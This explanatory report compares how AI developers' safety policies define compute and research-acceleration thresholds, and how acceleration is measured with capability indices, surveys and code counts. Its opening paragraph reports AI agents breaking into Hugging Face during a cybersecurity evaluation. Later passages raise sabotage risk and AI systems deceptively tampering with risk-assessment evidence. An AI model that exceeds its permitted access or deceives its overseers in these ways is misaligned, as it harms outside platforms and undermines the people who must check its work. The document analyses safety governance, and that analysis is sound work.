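Events in 2026 pushed OpenAI to test models earlier. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the harm happened long before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could first use smaller runs and tests to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was testing models and safeguards during research, before internal use and before public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. These tests depend on how much access the model is about to get, regardless of how much effective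 compute has grown.

Google DeepMind also removed its sixfold figure when it revised its framework in 2025. It promised regular tests, with additional ones for models that showed an exceptional jump in ability. It also said it might test more often, or set its warning level lower, if the rate of progress made its safety buffer inadequate. It did not say how fast progress would have to be for that to happen.

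The old multiples looked more precise than they were. Outsiders could not calculate the effective compute of a company's models, so they mostly had to trust the company's claim that it had not reached a trigger. The newer rules fit the way companies now improve models, and outsiders can at least see whether a Risk Report appears on time. But phrases such as "significantly more capable" leave the company considerable freedom to decide when a test is due, and it has the most reason to use that freedom when progress is fast and testing would delay a release.

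### Fixed compute thresholds in law

Legislators chose a simpler measure, the raw computation used to train a model, with no adjustment for better algorithms. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A model crosses such a threshold only once, unlike a growth trigger, which it can set off repeatedly.

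OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the European and Californian rules, and it depends on the legal compute thresholds. The company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not depend on them, so a model below the thresholds could still need tests under that policy.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Small models have outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and better data or techniques applied after training can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. A fixed threshold would therefore include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. She recommended thresholds that change over time and measures of risk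 that do not rely on compute alone.

The pace of progress determines how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. If training became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after ln(10) / ln(3) years, or just over two. If efficiency improved at double that pace, it would take just over one year. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, which would subject more and more developers to the rules.

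In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. They agreed that compute is only a rough guide to risk and should not determine which safeguards a model needs, a decision they would leave to tests of dangerous abilities. But a developer can estimate compute cheaply before training begins, and a regulator can check it. The tests lack these advantages because they can't be run until the model exists.

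This answers the complaint about harmless models well, since they would face some extra scrutiny and then proceed. It works less well for a small, dangerous model, because the filter lets it through without triggering a test. Anthropic's own rule had the same weakness, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed, even though the company had adjusted its measure to account for better algorithms. The EU's law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But the Commission can do so only if someone has already noticed what the model can do.

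## When does faster AI research become a threshold in itself?

When progress speeds up, a growth trigger only brings the next test forward. Since 2024, some policies have also treated speed as a danger in itself. They set acceleration thresholds, which depend on how much AI speeds up AI progress rather than on what any one model can do.

### Why speed counts as a hazard

Most thresholds cover a single danger, but faster AI research makes all the dangers arrive sooner. Suppose a company expects its models to reach a biological threshold in six months, a cyberattack threshold in twelve and a sabotage threshold in twenty-four, and has timed its safeguards to match. If progress doubles in speed, the deadlines become three, six and twelve months. Every safeguard is then behind schedule, and the same staff have to speed up work on all of them at once.

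OpenAI warns that a major acceleration could also produce new capabilities and risks faster than its current oversight could identify them, including risks to human control of the AI. In 2025 it took self-improvement out of the broader category "model autonomy" and began to track it separately, reasoning that a rapid acceleration would be hard to follow and might do irreversible harm.

Acceleration from AI can also compound, because better models can help researchers build still better models, which then speed up the research again. A company that doubles its research staff may progress faster, but the new staff don't automatically produce more researchers. Anthropic intends its threshold to capture the start of this compounding process, which it calls "dramatic recursive self-improvement".

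Google DeepMind's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also addresses model theft. Someone who stole a model that could do AI research, and had enough computers to run it, could use it to develop other dangerous abilities, whereas a stolen model that was dangerous only in biology would provide just that one.

AI might also speed up safety research, which could let safeguards keep pace. This is plausible for work such as searching for jailbreaks or reading logs, but less so for trials with human volunteers or rebuilding a data centre to keep out spies. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. If those systems were good at deception, the company would have to consider whether they had tampered with the evidence.

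Anthropic's threshold formally covers AI research and any other field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because AI research suits the models' current strengths and is easier to assess. When Anthropic added the threshold in 2024, it thought that automated AI research might also be an early warning of automated research in other fields.

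### How Anthropic's definition changed

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could either do all the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online commentary, quotes this wording.

Anthropic gave the second test a number. It took the effective compute of the world's most capable model and asked whether one year's growth, observed or projected, equalled two years' growth at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. In the 2025 edition of the policy, Anthropic explained how it had estimated that average:

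4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training run) ≈ 35-fold a year

Two years of growth at that rate gives 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. It took the first two factors from published research, but the third was its own informal estimate. If the third factor were really 2, the threshold would be growth of about 550-fold in a year, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. Some of the error would cancel out if Anthropic estimated current growth the same way.

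The number also covered acceleration from any cause. The threshold was about a model's ability to cause acceleration, but in principle a company could have reached the number by buying chips. If algorithms and later improvements had continued at their usual combined rate of 8.4-fold a year, training compute would have had to grow 146-fold in a year instead of 4.2-fold. No company was likely to manage that, but a smaller surge in compute could have reduced the contribution needed from AI.

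In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5, a much higher threshold, was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. A company could automate its most junior research jobs and still depend on senior staff for ideas and on limited computing power for experiments, so its overall pace might hardly change.

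At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. At AI R&D-5, it expected to need a similar case and at least ASL-4 security, which would protect model weights against theft by states.

As a quick check, Anthropic considered a model below both thresholds if it could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding AI R&D-4 hard to rule out. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but no longer wanted to rely on that judgement alone. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, which meant doing much of what the threshold required.

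Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer contained the entry-level threshold. A new threshold covered AI systems that companies rely on so heavily that sabotage could be catastrophic. For research, Anthropic now asked whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The wording no longer mentioned effective compute, so readers could take "progress" to mean either researchers' output or models' abilities.

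In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic settled on the abilities of models, or "AI aggregate capabilities". The same revision changed the baseline. Anthropic would compare the current rate with the rate it would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly to research, rather than with the rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic described the revision as minor on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog. The new baseline was surely one of them, because it replaced a historical average with an estimate of a hypothetical rate.

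Under that April baseline, AI could count as having doubled the rate of progress even if progress was no faster than before. This would happen if AI did more and more of the research while new ideas became harder to find, so that progress continued at its old rate but would have fallen to less than half that rate without AI. In July Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because the forces slowing progress might keep cancelling out the help from AI. Version 3.4 therefore added a second, historical baseline. It also requires that the trend "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, where the April version said "could". Anthropic conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

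### The current wording, clause by clause

A company can cross Anthropic's current threshold by substitution or by acceleration. Substitution means the company's models could replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those people cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would presumably qualify.

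The substitution test is demanding because it requires models to be able to replace all the researchers. If research consisted of ten equally long tasks and AI could do nine of them almost instantly, the staff could produce ten times as much, but the models would fail the test because people would still have to do the tenth task. The acceleration test can detect a case like this. Conversely, models might replace all the researchers one for one without speeding up research, which only the substitution test would detect.

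The acceleration test first requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress. The word "expect" lets the company act on a forecast before the faster trend shows up in finished models. The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic must be in the forecast or how far ahead the forecast may extend. Anthropic acted on a forecast in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold.

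The rate must be double both baselines. One is the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has actually observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. The higher baseline therefore sets the bar:

required pace = 2 × the higher of (expected pace without AI, fastest past pace without AI)

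The table shows how this works if the fastest past pace without AI was 10 points a year on some capabilities index.

| Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | Doubled under the April 2026 wording? | Doubled under the July 2026 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Yes (needs 8) | No (needs 20) |
| 10 | 20 | Yes (needs 20) | Yes (needs 20) |
| 15 | 25 | No (needs 30) | No (needs 30) |

The first row is the odd case that led to the July revision. In the last row, progress is two and a half times the fastest past pace without AI, but it still does not meet the threshold. Something other than AI, such as a boom in chip-building, would have raised the pace to 15 anyway, and AI has not doubled that.

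It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Plausibility is a low standard of proof, which suits a warning sign. But the requirement adds less than it seems to, because Anthropic already has to decide how much AI contributed when it estimates what the pace would have been without AI.

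The requirement about continuation is stricter. Anthropic has to judge that the trend is likely to produce even greater acceleration, so a new tool that doubled everyone's speed once and led to nothing further would not be enough. Even if Anthropic had conclusively measured a doubling, it would still need a forecast to conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

The threshold's current wording doesn't specify whose progress counts. In 2025 Anthropic tracked the world's most capable model, regardless of who had built it. The current wording refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" in general and to rates that "we" have observed. If a rival doubled its pace and Anthropic did not, Anthropic could reasonably conclude either that the threshold had been met or that it had not.

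### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In May 2026 the company still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. This measures how much the model helps researchers, which is the interpretation Anthropic rejected for its own threshold. OpenAI treats High as a time to prepare. It requires better security at this level, but its table of safeguards does not call for protections against misuse before release, whereas it does at the High level for biology.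 By then OpenAI also wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at the next level.

That next level, Critical, is fully automated AI research, with models that can recursively improve themselves. OpenAI gives two indicators of it, and either is sufficient. The leading indicator, which can appear before any speed-up shows in finished models, is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must be able to sustain this pace for several months.

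OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a generation would take at five times the 2024 pace, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company would go from producing 2.6 generations a year to 13. OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical levels, including this one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind make no such definite promise to stop at any of their current acceleration thresholds, but OpenAI's promise also applies at a much more extreme point.

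Google also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and the result is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, for about the same total cost.

Google recommends security level 3 for models that accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that automate it, on a scale based on RAND's work. It expects acceleration to come from many models built into a company's way of working, so stealing the weights of one model would be less useful, and Google sees less reason for very costly security. But anyone with a model that fully automates research and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond those covered in the rest of the policy. Google therefore recommends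 exceptional security for automation, even if it greatly hinders innovation, and it stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

Google can continue development at either level if it considers its security adequate. But it requires a safety case before an external release or a high-risk internal use. A safety case is an argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google gives automating AI research as an example of a high-risk internal use. Covering internal use is sensible because a model can speed up research without leaving the company.

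Google also allows its own rate of progress as evidence of how much a model can help with AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that research than it does, so its own experience should be a fair guide. Testing for biological weapons is different, because attackers may work harder than a company's testers to draw out what a model can do.

METR collected the wording of several smaller or less detailed thresholds as of December 2025. Magic, which develops coding models, set its threshold at either a dramatic acceleration in effective compute or the ability to replace high-level researchers. Microsoft's Critical level required a model to automate all AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs". Amazon's threshold also required full automation, specifically of research and development on models that would themselves pose severe risks.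 Meta had no separate threshold for automated research, but took it into account as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities.

The cost conditions can determine whether models cross a threshold. Models that could do all of a company's AI research at three times the cost of its researchers would cross Anthropic's substitution threshold, but probably not Google's and certainly not Microsoft's.

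### The definitions on one scale

Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's one-fifth are both statements about pace. To compare them, it helps to separate the part of progress that AI research can speed up directly from the part that depends on building and buying more computers. If compute contributes a share *c* of normal progress, measured in logarithms, and AI makes algorithmic progress *a* times as fast, then:

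overall speed-up = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. In Anthropic's example, progress over a given period is normally 9×, with 3× from compute and 3× from algorithms. If algorithms advance three times as fast, they gain 3³ = 27× in the same period, while compute still gains 3×. The product is 81×, or 9², which is again double the normal pace.

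| Overall pace | Algorithmic speed-up needed, with equal shares | Yearly growth in effective compute, if the normal rate is 35-fold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2× | About 207-fold | None with a number |
| 2× | 3× | 1,225-fold | Anthropic's acceleration test |
| 5× | 9× | About 53 million-fold | OpenAI's lagging indicator |

The last row converts OpenAI's rule only roughly, since OpenAI counts model generations and compares them with 2024. But the gap between the two companies' thresholds is very large under any conversion. If a developer's pace had tripled and the other conditions held, it would be well past Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but still far from OpenAI's lagging indicator. At that pace, OpenAI would have to stop only if it had recognised the leading indicator.

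The speedup needed to double the overall pace of progress also depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. In Anthropic's 35-fold estimate, compute supplies about 40%, so everything else would have to advance about 2.7 times as fast. If compute supplied three-quarters, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast.

OpenAI's High level has no fixed place in the table, but it would probably come before a doubling of the overall pace. If assistants doubled what researchers produced, and algorithms improved twice as fast as a result, the overall pace would rise by half. Google's acceleration level could be almost anywhere in the table, because Google does not put a number on "substantially".

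This calculation assumes that AI doesn't affect the supply of compute. If AI helped to design chips or earned the money to buy them, as it might, a smaller gain in algorithms would be enough to double the pace. However, the part of the speedup that came from extra compute might not count towards Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic lists compute among the causes other than automation.

### Vague terms, baselines and delay

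OpenAI's one-fifth depends on what counts as a generation, although it looks like the most exact of these figures. A company can give a small improvement a new name or release a large one in several steps. The comparison with o1 and o3 helps, because OpenAI could measure how much better o3 was than o1 and look for gains of the same size. Anthropic's factor of two is equally exact, but it applies to aggregate capabilities, which have no standard unit, so whether the pace has doubled can depend on the index used.

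Google's wording is the hardest to hold the company to, because "substantially" is vague and "any team" could mean a single team or every team. A small team with routine work might be easy to automate long before the most inventive one. An outsider or employee who believed that Google had crossed either level would have trouble proving it.

A fixed baseline such as 2024 is easy to look up, and a company cannot move it after the fact. But a comparison with 2024 also includes everything else that has sped up progress since then. If chips and investment alone made progress several times as fast as in 2024, OpenAI would be much closer to its lagging indicator before AI had contributed anything. OpenAI does require that the model cause the improvement, but it does not explain how to separate the model's effect from other causes.

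Anthropic's baselines address this problem but depend much more on judgement. No leading developer does its research without AI, so there is no current comparison, and the last period without significant help from AI grows more distant. A small difference in the estimate can also change the conclusion. If models improve by 20 points a year, an estimate that they would have improved by 10 points without AI means the pace has doubled, but an estimate of 11 means it hasn't.

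The speed-up of 2025 is hard to classify. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused it, but believed that AI had been key to sustaining the faster trends. If the faster rate counts as progress without significant AI contributions, it becomes part of the historical baseline, and Anthropic's next doubling is measured from that rate. Otherwise, the threshold is lower.

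A threshold can also come too late to be useful. Google's acceleration level is reached only once the speed-up has happened, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the new pace to last for several months. If that means three months, a company producing a new generation of models every four weeks will have completed three and begun a fourth, or about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Safeguards that were adequate at the start might be badly out of date by the time the company had to halt.

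Zinner reports that before its stock market listing in 2026, Anthropic told investors it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Google tries to allow for such delays by setting alert thresholds slightly below its main levels, so that a fast-improving model does not pass a main level between assessments. But an alert threshold for acceleration still depends on detecting some early sign of it.

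Leading indicators should provide one, but full automation is a poor indicator to use. In the ten-task example, research had already sped up enormously while people were still doing the last task. A company that watched only for models that could replace its researchers, or outperform the best of them, could miss a large acceleration before then.

Forecasts can give even earlier warning, which is why the word "expect" matters so much in Anthropic's policy. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they might check a trend, especially if the company keeps the data secret. Forecasts can also be wrong in either direction, and a company under commercial pressure has reason to prefer a forecast that lets it carry on.

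An intermediate threshold would reduce dependence on any single forecast. Anthropic had one, AI R&D-4, with safeguards that a company could realistically put in place, but removed it in February 2026. The current policy says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, but does not yet include one for automated research.

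## How can a company tell that progress has doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares rates of progress, so the company needs a measure of ability that works across several years. No single benchmark is enough, because tests that were hard in 2023 are now too easy to distinguish between good models, and every model from 2023 would score close to zero on today's hard tests. Companies and outside researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capabilities index, draw a line through the scores of past frontier models, and check whether the scores of recent models are rising faster.

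### From benchmarks to a slope

The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use when different candidates answer different questions. The method estimates how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time, from whatever scores are available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics problems:

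chance of solving a problem = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the problem. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

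Anthropic built its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It takes the best score for each of its models, drops any model that did not beat its predecessors, and fits a line with one bend in it. Then it calculates:

slope ratio = points per year after the bend / points per year before it

A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before. If Anthropic stretched the whole scale evenly, the ratio would stay the same. But a different set of benchmarks can change the ratio by stretching one part of the scale more than another.

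### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced this calculation in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The model scored well above the trend, but the size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic placed the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86, which is just short of doubling. With the bend at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

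The higher figure depends on one model and 61 days. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days later with the same score, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio about 2.9. Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It concluded that its models' scores had started rising faster, though the size of the change varied significantly with the method. It said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

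Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the old slope at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not count as a frontier model, and the slope ratio did not change. That rule is sensible for tracking a company's best models, but it prevents an unremarkable new model from lowering the ratio.

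The most likely ordinary explanation is that Mythos Preview was unusually large. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Benjamin Todd that it was about five times as large (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). A company that trains an unusually large model gets some of its future progress early, and it can't repeat that jump in size every two months. Todd also thought the result might be a fluke, or a sign that Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on Epoch's index. However, Mythos Preview may have arrived too late to help with Opus 4.7, in which case any boost from it would appear only in later models.

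A one-off jump and a faster trend look the same at first. Suppose scores rise by 13.6 points a year, jump by 5.8 points, and then go on rising at 13.6 points a year. Over two months that include the jump, progress looks 3.6 times as fast as before. Over a year it looks 1.4 times as fast, and over two years 1.2 times. If the trend itself had doubled, progress would still look twice as fast over the two years after the change.

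The public models of the next few months did not settle the question. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February and Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July. That is a gain of about 14 points a year, the same as Epoch's trend for all leading reasoning models since September 2024. But Epoch gives each score a 90% range of several points. If one score was too high and the other too low, the true pace could have been from about 5 to 25 points a year.

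These ranges are wide partly because few tests are still hard enough for the newest models. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them could pin down its score. METR has the same problem with its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), which covers nearly four doublings. In November, METR researchers found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

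Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they see only released models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace afterwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also included unreleased models, which raised the slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a jump alone a poor fit. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. If that is right, progress has sped up but has not doubled in speed.

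### Asking the staff

An index changes only when a new model is ready to test. A company can get an earlier sign by asking its researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic later explained that the estimate came from an informal, voluntary Slack poll in which 130 people picked from fixed options. The question gave 1.25× as an example, which may have influenced their answers.

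Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is unclear what employees mean when they report that AI makes them four times as productive. Taken literally, the answer means that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical employees worked four times as fast. But someone who finishes a few coding tasks in a quarter of the time might give the same answer without claiming that much.

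A METR trial in early 2025 showed how wrong such estimates can be. METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of this to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff now.

The trial is old evidence about weak models, but METR has had trouble repeating it. METR (2026) found that by February 2026 more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR was losing the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most, so a new trial would tend to understate the gain from AI.

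METR has tried substitutes that take less work. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven employees working with a coding agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13×. But the employees had chosen to use AI for these tasks, and might never have done some of them by hand. METR (2026) also surveyed people about how much AI raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

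The change in reported gains over time may be more reliable than the size of any one gain. Anthropic's researchers reported a gain of about 2× with Opus 4.6 in February and about 4× with Mythos Preview two months later. The increase could be real even if both figures are much too high.

### Counting code

Anthropic also counts the code its engineers produce. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was merging on average eight times as much code as in earlier years, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Kwa showed that this increase narrows the range of possible increases in research, though eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

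He divided a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting them. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on code, a standard economic model (called Cobb-Douglas) gives:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

If code increases by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and half of all time spent on code (*β* = 1/2), output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

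Extra code may be of little use without more of the other work that goes with it. To account for this, Kwa used a more general model, in which a number *σ* measures how easily code can replace other work. He assumed that researchers divide their time sensibly, and worked out what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold.

| *σ* | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher productivity |
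|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other work, and AI must have sped up coding enormously for the total to rise eightfold anyway. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved their time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Researcher productivity comes out at almost the same figure in both cases, thanks to a coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, the proportional change in productivity is roughly:

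*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)² / 2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.4. An *M* of 8 is close to that, so changing *σ* by one unit moves the answer by only about 2%. In late 2025, when code output was 2.5 times the old level, the same change would have moved it by about 12%.

Kwa's estimate still depends on whether eight times as much code is eight times as valuable. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer for the same work by a factor in the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4×. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code most gives productivity of 1.84× to 2.08×. Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before, or write it because it has become more fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5×, and noted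 that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### From productivity to progress

Research also depends on compute, so Kwa used a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of research = productivity^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same amount of compute, a 2.83-fold gain in productivity makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes about a 3.5-fold gain, and Kwa thought AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding to achieve that.

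Anthropic thinks that the gain speeds up progress much less. It estimated that its staff's fourfold gain would not double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40×. This implies an exponent of ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19. Todd's figures lie between the two. He cites Greenblatt's estimate that the real gain from Mythos Preview was about 1.6×, and says this would speed up progress about 1.2×, which implies an exponent of about 0.39.

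| Exponent | Pace after a 2.83× gain | Pace after a 4× gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Kwa) | 1.8× | 2.1× | 3.5× |
| 0.39 (implied by Todd) | 1.5× | 1.7× | 6× |
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.2× | 1.3× | 40× |

The staff's answer of 4× would therefore have put Anthropic past a doubling under one assumption and well short of one under another. Anthropic has not published how it calculated its figure. Its employees later estimated 12×, while scores rose 1.9 times as fast, which would imply an exponent of about 0.26 if AI caused the whole speed-up. If the employees overestimated, the true exponent is higher, and a smaller gain would double the pace.

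Progress can speed up a lot even when the exponent is low, because compute is growing too. In Kwa's example, compute increases eightfold over two years while productivity rises to 3.5×. This makes progress about five times as fast, although AI's help with research accounts for only a doubling.

### Testing research skill

Some tests directly measure whether a model can do research. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026.

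METR found far smaller gains on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain. The difference from Anthropic's result is probably due largely to the starting point, since slow code is easier to improve than code that experts have polished for two years. METR (2026) warned that a model may have seen the relevant ideas in its training data, so even a good result on the speedrun could be misleading.

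OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often agents succeed at its researchers' work. It estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that AI's ability to do it is growing more slowly than popular forecasts predict. His objection also applies to capabilities indices, which are built from tidy, checkable tasks like those in benchmarks.

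None of these tests measures the pace of progress. A model that does twice as many tasks on its own may not speed up research if people have to spend the time they save checking its work.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Epoch looked for acceleration across the industry in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only the earlier data each time, and checked which curve best predicted the results of models from the next six months. This is a better test than choosing a break by eye, because a curve that only fits past data well will predict badly. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three measures, reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Scores on the fourth, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and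 no outside tools, had risen in a straight line throughout.

The pace had already doubled once on some measures, around 2024, and Epoch linked this to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new way of training models can double the pace whether people or AI systems do the research. Epoch also warned that the measures showing faster progress lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and companies have concentrated their training.

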